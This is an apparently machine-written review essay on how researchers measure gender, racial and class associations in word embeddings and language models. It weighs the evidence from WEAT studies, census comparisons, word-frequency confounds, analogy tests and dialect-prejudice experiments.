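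Caliskan and colleagues' comparison with hiring is much weaker than their comparison with the IAT. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the applicants' names. Applicants with White names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues ran the WEAT on the names and found effect sizes of 1.50 with the IAT's long lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with a shorter pair of lists.

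In the preprint, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described this as replicating the résumé study. They wrote that they had assumed "semantic nearness to pleasantness as the correlate for an invitation to interview". The *Science* version omits that sentence and presents the result as additional evidence that implicit bias helps explain the hiring gap.

The calculation shows that the two sets of names have different associations on the web. It uses no data on employers, vacancies or résumés, so it can't show whether employers share those associations or act on them. A stronger test would check, name by name, whether the names with the least pleasant associations also drew the fewest interview invitations.

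The long list of unpleasant words makes the result harder still to interpret, because it contains "jail", "poverty" and "murder". A name might lie near these words because journalists reported on unequal imprisonment and poverty, rather than because anybody disliked people with that name. But the effect remained with the shorter list, which has only words like "nasty", "awful" and "failure", so the words about crime and hardship can't explain all of it.

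### Social facts

Caliskan and colleagues also compared the GloVe vectors with employment statistics. They scored each of 50 occupations on how much more strongly it was associated with women than with men, much as the WEAT scores a target word. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. Because each vector stands for a single word, they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that could not be shortened in this way. For 50 first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jordan, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

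A correlation of 0.90 means that the embedding puts the occupations in nearly the right order. It would be just as high if the text exaggerated every imbalance to the same degree. Garg and colleagues therefore also examined the scale. For each occupation, they calculated the difference between its distances from the average vector for men and the average vector for women. In Google News, this difference explained 46% of the variation in women's share of the workforce. That is less than the 81% implied by Caliskan and colleagues' correlation, but the two studies used different corpora, occupations and measures. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women were not measurably closer to either vector.

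They then compared embeddings trained on text from each decade between 1910 and 1990 with the census. The correlation was significant in every decade, and the relationship between an occupation's score and its share of women hardly changed. A score of -0.05, a slight lean towards men, corresponded to a workforce with about 12% women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved towards neutral as more women entered the occupations.

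Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent ethnic groups, and the scores again followed the census, though less closely for Asian Americans than for Hispanic Americans. They left "smith", the occupation nearest to White surnames, out of their regressions because Smith is a common surname and the word's position had little to do with the occupation.

The match with the census could mean that the embedding records who does which job, or only that it records stereotypes, which also follow who does which job. Garg and colleagues separated the two with a regression that included both. For stereotypes, they used people's ratings of how strongly each occupation is associated with men or women, collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Taken separately, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding and the workforce figures explained 41%.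 With both in the regression, only the ratings remained a significant predictor. Occupations that raters considered more feminine than the workforce figures would predict also tended to be more feminine in the embedding than those figures would predict, with a correlation of 0.65.

This is the most informative result in the paper because it compares attitudes with facts, but it does not show that facts are irrelevant. When two predictors overlap, a regression tends to favour the one with less measurement error. The raters judged the same words that the embedding represents, while the workforce figures came from 2015 and the news articles from earlier years. The safer conclusion is that the text contains people's stereotypes in addition to the facts that may have given rise to them.

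In some cases the text departs from the facts. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate embedding on Google Books for each decade of the twentieth century and measured the angles between lines for wealth, education, gender and other aspects of class. The line for wealth leaned slightly towards women, although American men earned more and owned more, so the embedding would mislead anyone who used it to find out who had the money. Among the nouns most closely tied to wealth in the 1900s were "perfume", "jewels" and "gems". Kozlowski and colleagues cite the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. If that is right, the books linked wealth to women because women wore the jewels.

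Throughout the century, whether a word in the books suggested an employer or a worker also had a surprisingly weak connection with whether it suggested wealth. Refinement and social standing were much better indicators that a word suggested wealth.

The main change was in education, which had only a weak link to wealth in 1900 but the strongest of all by the 1990s. For each decade, Kozlowski and colleagues took the 50,000 most common words and used each word's associations with education and cultivation, meaning refined taste, to predict its association with wealth. In the first half of the century, if two words were equally associated with cultivation, the one more associated with education was slightly less associated with wealth. Education apparently suggested wealth only to the extent that it suggested refinement, and it could also suggest that a person had to work for a living. By the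 1990s, education was strongly linked to wealth independently of cultivation. Schooling had by then become much more important for getting a well-paid job, so the associations in text changed in the same direction as the economy, though the study doesn't test whether one caused the other.

The other relations between the lines barely changed over the hundred years, although individual words moved a good deal along them. Early in the century, the words closest to the employer's end included "lords", "earl" and "bishop", and late in the century they included "speculator" and "mogul". Kozlowski and colleagues also list results they can't explain, such as "patient" and "expectancy" near the worker's end in recent decades, and warn that one can always invent a story for such a finding. They limit their conclusions to a "literary public", since poor and marginalised people seldom got into print.

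About half of all people are women, so if text simply recorded that fact, words for people in general would be equally close to words for women and words for men. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that in vectors trained on 630 billion words of web text, 30 words such as "person" and "humanity" were on average closer to words for men. The average difference in cosine was only 0.017, but the effect size was 0.465, which is close to medium by convention. The effect was smaller for 538 personality adjectives (0.286) and for 252 verbs for things that people do or have done to them (0.264).

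Bailey and colleagues also predicted that stereotypes would be lopsided. If "man" stands for people in general, it should appear in similar contexts to words for all sorts of traits, while "woman" should be tied to feminine ones. As predicted, words for women were closer to traits like "compassionate" than to traits like "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. A WEAT score would not show this imbalance, just as it did not show the similar one that Apsel and Jones found in the gender and career test.

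The result was the same with GloVe vectors and with a corpus of medical research and clinical notes. Word frequency didn't explain it, since words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text. The result also held after Bailey and colleagues took words like "he" and "man" off the list of words for men, because English speakers have long used them for people of either sex. But removing "he" from the list doesn't remove it from the corpus. If writers follow "a person" with "he", then "person" shares a neighbour with "Mr" and "male", and second-order co-occurrence will draw them together. The habit of writing "he" for anyone may therefore still account for part of the result. Critics of that habit would call it an instance of the same bias, but it is a convention of grammar, and we can't infer from it what each writer believed.

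### Can text form attitudes?

Bailey and colleagues write that shared concepts of this kind "both reflect and reinforce widespread ways of thinking". Their measurements support the claim that these concepts reflect ways of thinking. To argue that the concepts also reinforce them, they rely on sociological theory and on evidence that children are sensitive to statistical patterns in the language around them. Papers in this literature often move from the first claim to the second, which needs a different kind of evidence.

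In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared languages to see whether word associations match human attitudes. They used results from the Implicit Association Test on careers and family, taken by about 657,000 people in 39 countries. For each country's main language, they used embeddings trained on Wikipedia and, where available, on film and television subtitles. To check the method, they compared the embeddings' gender scores for 4,671 English words with people's ratings of the same words. The correlations were 0.63 for subtitles and 0.59 for Wikipedia.

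Languages whose text linked men more strongly with careers also tended to have speakers who showed a stronger link on the IAT. The correlation was 0.50 for subtitles, which covered 20 languages, and 0.48 for Wikipedia, which covered 25. With so few languages these estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for subtitles runs from 0.08 to 0.77. The link in the text did not reliably correlate with how strongly people said they associate careers with men when asked directly. Kozlowski and colleagues found a match with openly stated associations, but they compared words within one country, which is an easier test than comparing the strength of a single association across countries.

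Countries whose language showed a stronger association in the subtitles also tended to have fewer women among their graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (a correlation of -0.55). The correlation for Wikipedia was -0.19, which is not significant.

Lewis and Lupyan set out three explanations for such correlations. Text may reflect attitudes that people already have, it may help to create those attitudes, or some third factor may influence both. They state that a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Their data suggest one candidate for the third factor, since countries with older populations had stronger associations on the IAT (0.64), even after Lewis and Lupyan adjusted for the age of the people who took it. Wealth is another candidate. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic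 countries* bases its finding on text in 82 languages on Wikipedia and 75 on the wider web. Because rich countries usually have older populations, the effects of age, wealth and text are difficult to separate with a few dozen languages.

They tried to narrow the possibilities in two ways. First, they compared Britain with the United States on 31 IATs, using data from more than 200,000 people and a preregistered prediction. Where American text had the stronger association, Americans tended to show it more strongly on the IAT, and the same held for the British. Grammar can't explain this, because the two countries share it. But the countries differ in many other ways that could affect both the text and the test results.

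The other approach relied on features of language that change slowly, such as separate words for a waiter and a waitress. Present-day speakers mostly inherited these words rather than coining them to express their current attitudes. Languages with more of these words had stronger associations in their text, and their speakers tended to show stronger associations on the IAT. This is Lewis and Lupyan's best argument that language itself influences attitudes. But a society that has long divided work by sex may have passed down both the paired words and the attitudes. Related languages are also not independent cases, because they inherited much of their vocabulary and grammar from the same ancestor.

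Grammatical gender also complicates the measurement. A Spanish writer has to choose between "enfermera" and "enfermero" for a nurse, and the articles and adjectives around the noun change with it, so the noun shares neighbours with the word for "woman" or "man" for purely grammatical reasons. *A World Full of Stereotypes?* cites earlier WEATs that found gender and ethnic associations in German and French, but stresses that stereotypes differ between languages and that researchers have to examine each language separately.

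Lewis and Lupyan drew different lessons from their study. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, Lupyan says that the correlation's persistence under various controls "does suggest a causal influence". Lewis points out that critics have questioned the IAT's reliability, and calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

Caliskan and colleagues go further than either in proposing to treat transmission through language as the "null hypothesis" for prejudice. Anyone who explains a prejudiced decision by explicit beliefs or by institutions would first have to show that the person was not just reproducing patterns absorbed with the language. Their results make this possibility worth testing, because they show that text contains enough information to learn the associations from. But a null hypothesis usually assumes that a proposed cause has no effect, while this one assumes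 that a particular cause is at work until somebody rules it out. A WEAT cannot show that a person learned an association by reading, since the person may have learned it from seeing who works as a nurse.

Bhatia offers an account of how such learning could work. He applied latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, to American newspapers from 1994 to 1997, so that the text came from roughly the same time and place as the people who took the early IATs. The usual associations with names appeared, and they were strongest when he compressed the table to a moderate number of dimensions. With too many dimensions, the model doesn't extend what it learns about some women's names to others, and with too few, it starts to mix women's names with men's. At a moderate number, it treats women's names as a group and extends the associations of some to all. If human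 memory generalises in a similar way, readers could come to associate a name with weakness without ever having seen the two together, but it would take experiments on people to show that they do.

Lewis and Lupyan describe one small experiment of this kind, in which Cimpian and Markman told children about an invented game called "gorp". Some children heard that girls are really good at it, and others that there is a girl who is really good at it. Those who heard the general statement were more likely to conclude that the game was typical of girls. The experimenters chose the wording, so the language did cause the belief in this case. However, the children had no experience of the game to compare with what they heard, whereas most people's beliefs about nurses can also draw on the many nurses they have met.

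A study of real reading would have to vary what people read and measure their attitudes before and after. Schoolbooks would suit this well, because researchers can find out which pupils used them. *Sexist textbooks* (2024) does the first part of this work by measuring gender associations in 1,255 books from 34 countries, using both an embedding and a count of sentences that mention an occupation together with a man or a woman. The paper acknowledges that the count is flawed, because "he went to the doctor" adds to the association between doctors and men even if the doctor is a woman. Using such measurements, a researcher could follow pupils whose schools replace their books and compare them with pupils whose schools keep the old ones.

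## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Comparing pupils who use different schoolbooks would be informative only if the books' scores measured associations rather than another property of the text. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) notes that no standard exists for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure. Researchers who doubted the WEAT and similar methods have therefore devised their own tests, and several have found that scores can change for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

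### Word frequency

If people in one American city write about Black people with more hostility than people in another, embeddings trained on the two cities' text ought to differ. To look for such differences, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas and then continued the training separately with 500,000 tweets from each. In each resulting model they ran the WEAT on White and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words. They then compared the scores with five local measures of racial attitudes and segregation. These are the standardised regression coefficients:

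| Local measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black names' share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black bias on the IAT | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Warmer feelings towards White people | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | -0.19 | -0.10 | -0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23 | -0.18 | -0.08 |
| Residential segregation | -0.19 | -0.12 | -0.12 |

All five relationships remained significant with the standard controls, including poverty, education, population density and region, which would normally count as a robust result. But in three of them, areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, the opposite of what would be expected. None of the five was significant after van Loon and colleagues adjusted for the share of names in the tweets that were distinctively Black.

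Their explanation is word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put words of similar frequency near each other, whatever the words mean. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words. Where few Black people live, Black names are rare in local tweets, so the anti-Black score goes up even if nobody there has written anything hostile.

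The regression alone does not prove this. For segregation, the coefficient is the same with the name control as with the standard controls, so it did not vanish. Adjusting for name frequency could also remove part of a real effect if people who dislike a group rarely mention its members.

A more decisive test is to measure bias in text that can't contain any. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) randomly shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens. This kept each word's frequency but removed any meaningful pattern in which words appeared near it. In embeddings trained on the shuffled text, common words were still closer to words for men, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words were closer to words for women.

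Valentini and colleagues suspect that common words lean towards men because the words for men are themselves more common. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, so a common word resembles "he" partly because both are common. In a ready-made GloVe embedding, the roughly 3,200 most common words also lean strongly towards men.

They recommend comparing a word's PMI with words for women to its PMI with words for men. In the invented corpus described earlier, shuffling would leave "nurse" in about 10 of the "she" windows and 20 of the "he" windows, as expected by chance, so both PMIs would be 0. On the shuffled Wikipedia, this measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly towards men throughout. However, it captures only first-order co-occurrence.

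This makes Apsel and Jones's results more valuable, because they found most of the WEAT associations by counting, without trained vectors. But their scores don't resolve the doubts about the tests on Black names, because rarity can lower those scores too.

### The choice of words

All of these methods need lists of words, known as seeds, to stand for a group or an idea. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which reused lists from earlier research. Some lists already contained the stereotype they were supposed to detect. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". If "mom" counts as a word for housework, words for women are bound to score as close to housework.

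Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by imagining a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews and measured how close six published lists of words for women lay to unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists for romance but varied widely for the history and biography genre. Depending on the list, the two genres looked either alike or very different.

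Part of this disagreement is reasonable. One list begins with "woman", "girl" and "she", while another includes "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and reviewers of history books may well write about nuns in a particular way. The problem arises when a researcher draws a conclusion about women in general from one list.

Lists of names for different groups can also overlap. Published lists of Black and White surnames both include "Harris" and "Robinson", because many Americans in both groups have those names. Antoniak and Mimno found that an embedding separated these two lists by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for lists of female and male relatives. Short lists can also exaggerate a difference. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated a test of men's and women's names with a longer list and found the two groups much less separated than earlier results suggested.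 Caliskan and colleagues used only sixteen names to obtain their effect size of 1.81 for careers and family.

How researchers pair the words can matter too. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who published the "doctor" and "nurse" analogy, found a gender line by taking the differences between paired words, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", and looking for the direction those differences share. When Antoniak and Mimno scrambled the pairs, no single direction stood out. With pairs for social class, scrambling produced a line that explained more of the variation than sensible pairs such as "richest" and "poorest" did. Kozlowski and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the differences, because the average is the same however the words are paired.

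Small corpora also add random error. Historians and literary scholars often work with collections like Antoniak and Mimno's sample of the *New York Times*, which has 7.2 million words, about a hundred-thousandth of the text used to train the best-known GloVe vectors. Antoniak and Mimno trained 20 models on resampled versions of each collection, the remedy that Jurafsky and Martin recommend. But averaging over models can't remove a distortion that shifts every model in the same direction. Valentini and colleagues averaged over five shuffled corpora, and the false bias towards men remained.

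### Analogies

Analogies such as "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse" made the bias of embeddings famous, but they are poor evidence for it. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to…", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "doctor", adds the vector for "woman", and looks for the nearest word. As Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out, the usual code excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, so it can never return "doctor". They removed the restriction and asked a Google News embedding three well-known questions again:

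| Question | Usual code | Restriction removed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

However, the answers in the last column don't show that the embedding is unbiased. "Man" and "woman" have similar vectors, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the point only a little, and the nearest word is often still the one the calculation started from. Without the restriction, the program also returns "king" for "man is to king as woman is to…", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The answer "homemaker" shows that it was the nearest of the words the program could choose, but not that the embedding puts it where "computer programmer" ought to be.

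Other settings also affect the answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues designed a second formula, which accepts only pairs of words that lie close together, and they searched only the 50,000 most common words. With those settings, man is to "doctor" as woman is to "midwife". Searching 100,000 words changes the answer to "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th and so was excluded from the smaller search. A stricter limit on distance can change it to "nurse" or just "doctors". "Gynecologist" may not be a stereotype about women's jobs, since it could mean a doctor who treats women, just as man is to "doctor" as dog is to "veterinarian" in the same embedding.

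People also choose which analogies to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that included "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round and had in fact found the reverse analogy. They corrected the mistake in later versions, one of which gives "warzone" as an answer for Muslims. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce that result, the word ranked 7,172nd on average. Judgements by outside raters are not fully independent either. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), raters were given the doctor and nurse analogy as an example of a stereotype before they were asked to pick out stereotypes themselves.

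### Agreement with people

Comparing scores with people's ratings can catch some of these errors. For example, an embedding may score a word as bad because it is rare, a mistake raters are unlikely to make. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, such as nurses, judges and thugs, on 17 dimensions, including gender, age, race, goodness, power, and links to institutions such as the family. They compared these answers, and those from three older surveys, with scores from twelve ready-made embeddings, using several methods of drawing the lines.

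The average correlation between the embeddings and the survey was 0.32, well below the 0.76 to 0.90 that Kozlowski and colleagues reported for gender. The choice of dimension mattered more than the choice of method. Embeddings matched the survey well on gender and on links to institutions, but poorly on race. Joseph and Morgan add that Garg and colleagues found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

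These results don't show that text contains few racial associations. Embeddings matched the survey best on dimensions where average ratings varied most between kinds of people (a correlation of 0.91). If people think that most of the groups on a list are about equally likely to be Black, the remaining differences are small and hard for an embedding to reproduce. Joseph and Morgan warn that a list of strongly racialised but ungendered identities might well reverse the result.

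For single beliefs, they checked whether the best embedding for each dimension put pairs of identities in the same order as the survey did. It did so for about 75% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing, and almost always when the beliefs were extreme. On the scale for how likely someone is to be Black, it ordered "thug" and "criminal" perfectly against other identities but did worse with "liberal". Researchers can therefore trust the ends of such a scale more than its middle, where most words are.

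*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) reports 52 comparisons with people's ratings. The comparisons went well beyond kinds of people, to include animals by size and cities by cost, but race was not among the features. The median correlation was 0.47. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender, and the lowest was -0.15, for cities by cost. The raters mostly agreed with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the failures.

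The result for names probably overstates how well the method works. Grand and colleagues deliberately chose 20 common men's names, 20 common women's names and 10 that both have, which gives the wide spread that Joseph and Morgan found favourable to such measurements. Grand and colleagues also showed that researchers must measure both ends of a scale. When they measured closeness to words like "big" without subtracting closeness to words like "small", the median correlation fell to 0.06. A finding that some group lies close to "poor" is therefore nearly useless unless the researcher has also measured how close it lies to "rich".

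### From associations to unequal treatment

Engineers have used the WEAT to predict whether a system built on an embedding will treat people unequally, but none of these comparisons can justify that use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the prediction holds, using two tasks. One was coreference, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to connect "she" with the farmer. The other task was detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish.

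One study made embeddings more or less stereotyped by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. For each version, it computed WEAT scores, trained systems for coreference resolution and hate speech detection, and measured how much their accuracy differed between groups. If WEAT predicted unequal treatment, its scores would rise and fall with these accuracy gaps. For coreference, the correlation was moderate with word2vec but absent with fastText, another embedding method. For hate speech, there was no consistent relationship, and under some conditions it was negative.

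The most convincing reply is that the two measurements used different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tests of the systems themselves. It found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 produced a coreference system with an accuracy gap of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) ran the opposite experiment on language models. It measured the association on a different dataset from the behaviour, and a strong correlation from earlier work disappeared.

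The evidence on current language models is thinner, and it concerns what the models write rather than distances between word vectors. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. In one task, each model was given only a surname and divided 100 points among possible answers about the person's school or university. In the other, it scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using files that differed only in the surname.

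Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames 62 more points for high-status answers than common surnames, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more. Rare surnames, included to check whether frequency explained the difference, did not have the same effect. Yet in both models the surname made practically no difference to applicants' scores. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20, which is not significant.

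Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship between association scores and behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), a study of altruism rather than prejudice, found a correlation of -0.63 between the two in a pilot with eight models, and 0.22 in the full study. The near-zero effects within individual models are better evidence. But the applicants' files contained plenty of relevant information, which left little for a surname to influence. A stereotype might matter more when a model has almost no other information about a person.

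Other recent work does find a connection. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examines attitudes to a variety of Dutch associated with young people from several ethnic groups. Models with stronger stereotypical associations also gave more stereotypical ratings when asked directly, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.67 in two versions of the test, though these were ratings rather than decisions about people. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies may have missed a connection because they measured associations and behaviour with different metrics. Using the same metric for both, it reports evidence that bias carries over from pre-trained models. Together, these studies suggest that an association predicts behaviour when the two tests closely resemble each other, and much less reliably when they don't.

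### Which findings survive

The ordering of occupations and first names by gender holds up well. Caliskan and colleagues' scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each occupation, and word frequency could explain that only if the names of men's occupations also appeared far more often in text. The general finding that text links family with women more than with men is also sound, since Apsel and Jones found it by counting. Its effect size is not reliable, because it depends on a few names.

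The link between Black names and unpleasant words is less certain. It appears in several embeddings and in Apsel and Jones's counts, but the rarity of Black names could contribute to all of these results. A fairer test would use White and Black names that are equally common in the corpus. Bailey and colleagues' finding that "person" lies closer to words for men needs a similar check, because Valentini and colleagues found a false lean towards men in common words. Bailey and colleagues' own check on word frequency partly addresses this concern.

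Comparisons between periods, places or languages are less reliable. Garg and colleagues' match with the census within each decade is fairly reliable, but their finding that occupations became more gender-neutral on average from the 1950s is less certain, because "she" becoming more common relative to "he" could produce the same shift. Lewis and Lupyan's comparison of 25 languages has a related problem. Spanish speakers, for example, often leave out the pronoun where English speakers need "he" or "she", so the frequencies of gendered words differ because of grammar. Both results may still be right, but shuffling the words in each corpus and repeating the measurement would show how much of each result comes from word frequency.

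Analogies do not reliably measure bias, and differences in WEAT scores between cities do not reliably measure local racism. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider the WEAT a good way to describe human texts, but advise against using it to judge a system. A company that wants to know whether its hiring software treats applicants equally has to give the software matched applications and compare the results.

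## Do large language models still carry these associations?

A WEAT is awkward to run on hiring software built on a large language model, because such a model doesn't represent "nurse" with a single vector. It starts with a fixed vector for each token, as word2vec would, then passes it through layers that adjust it to the surrounding words. The word "black" starts with the same vector in "black umbrella" and "black voters" but ends with a different one in each. A word can therefore carry an association in one sense but not another, so any score depends on the sentences the researcher chooses.

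Researchers can still measure the fixed vectors at the start of a large language model. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) drew lines between opposites, as *The Geometry of Culture* had done for class and gender. They checked where 301 words fell along 28 such lines, such as kind to cruel and foolish to wise. A sample of 1,750 Americans had rated the same words on the same scales. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the words' positions correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The match was somewhat weaker in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

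Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people's ratings on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In the language models, three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation; they would have accounted for about 11% if the 28 lines had been unrelated. The first was clearly good versus bad and the third was roughly activity, but the second didn't match strength. It ran from words like "plain" to words like "spicy", and Kozlowski and colleagues call it vibrancy.

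Because the lines overlap, moving a word along one also changes its position on the others. When the researchers moved the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call winter kind. The more closely two lines pointed the same way, the larger this side effect was. If words for social groups behave similarly and writers link a group with one unfavourable trait, a model could also link that group with others that nobody attributed to it. These Gemma models still had this structure after Google had trained them to follow instructions.

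When asked to rate words, models also give ratings that resemble people's. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions by 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but size explained only about 16% of the variation in closeness.

### Asking, pairing and deciding

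A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. Developers usually train it further, often by having people judge its answers and then making it more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. One aim is to stop it from writing insults and crude generalisations about groups.

To find out what this training achieves, a researcher can ask the model outright whether women are bad at managing people. The researcher can also have it pair words like "salary" and "wedding" with the names Ben and Julia, or decide which of the two should run a management workshop. Psychologists call the direct question an explicit test and the word pairing an implicit one. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) also count decisions and generated stories as implicit tests. "Direct" and "indirect" are safer terms for a language model, since none of these tests shows that it has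 conscious or unconscious attitudes.

GPT-4 did very well on direct tests. One of them, BBQ, includes questions about people that the accompanying text doesn't answer, and GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, preprint 2024, published 2025) reports this result and then describes how differently the model behaved on indirect tests. The paper uses "bias" to mean stereotypical associations.

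Their main test adapts the IAT. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, and writes one label after each word. To calculate the score, they find the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype, add the two shares, and subtract 1. The score runs from -1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. In one typical reply, five of the seven words that GPT-4 marked "girl" were humanities subjects and five of the seven it marked "boy" were sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43. With the labels "black" and "white", GPT-4 once gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

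Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found associations on 19 of 21 topics. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the association favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher scores.

In the decision test, a model first wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two tasks or jobs between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Each one-point rise in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. To calculate this relationship, Bai and colleagues put both tests in one prompt. GPT-4's word pairings were therefore already in its context when it made the decision, and some of the correlation may come from consistency with that earlier answer.

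The format of the decision also mattered. When GPT-4 gave a yes-or-no answer about one person at a time, it approved 97% of favourable assignments for members of marginalised groups and 93% for others. It still approved unfavourable assignments more often for marginalised groups (85%) than for others (59%).

### Judging speakers by dialect

A language model can also respond to a group that the prompt doesn't name. Since about 1960, sociolinguists have played people recordings in two languages or dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this method to text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English.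 One begins "I be so happy" in the first dialect and "I am so happy" in the second. The prompts, which never mention race, have the model complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be like. The researchers then compare the probability of each adjective after the two versions.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now several generations old. The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with text in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the negative associations with the dialect "dialect prejudice" and a form of covert racism, so in their usage a model can be prejudiced about a group even when the prompt doesn't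 mention the group.

The effect carried over to hypothetical decisions. Models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In mock trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favored conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they favored death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The relevant finding is the gap between the dialects. The percentages themselves are a poor guide to how a model would handle a real case, since the models favored convicting most defendants in both dialects with no evidence against them. The figures combine the matched tweets with a second set in which the dialects also differed in topic,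 though Hofmann and colleagues report consistent results for both sets.

They also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from -2 to 2, the favourability of the models' adjectives rose from -0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans. For speakers of the dialect, it went from -1.15 to -1.03, which is not a significant change.

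The main effect also appears in somewhat newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for twelve traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated African American English lower for intelligence, politeness and articulateness, and higher for aggression. The gap grew when they rated both versions side by side, as they would when ranking candidates. Two tweets with the same meaning differ only in dialect, so in a direct comparison the dialect is likely to decide any rating that would otherwise be a tie.

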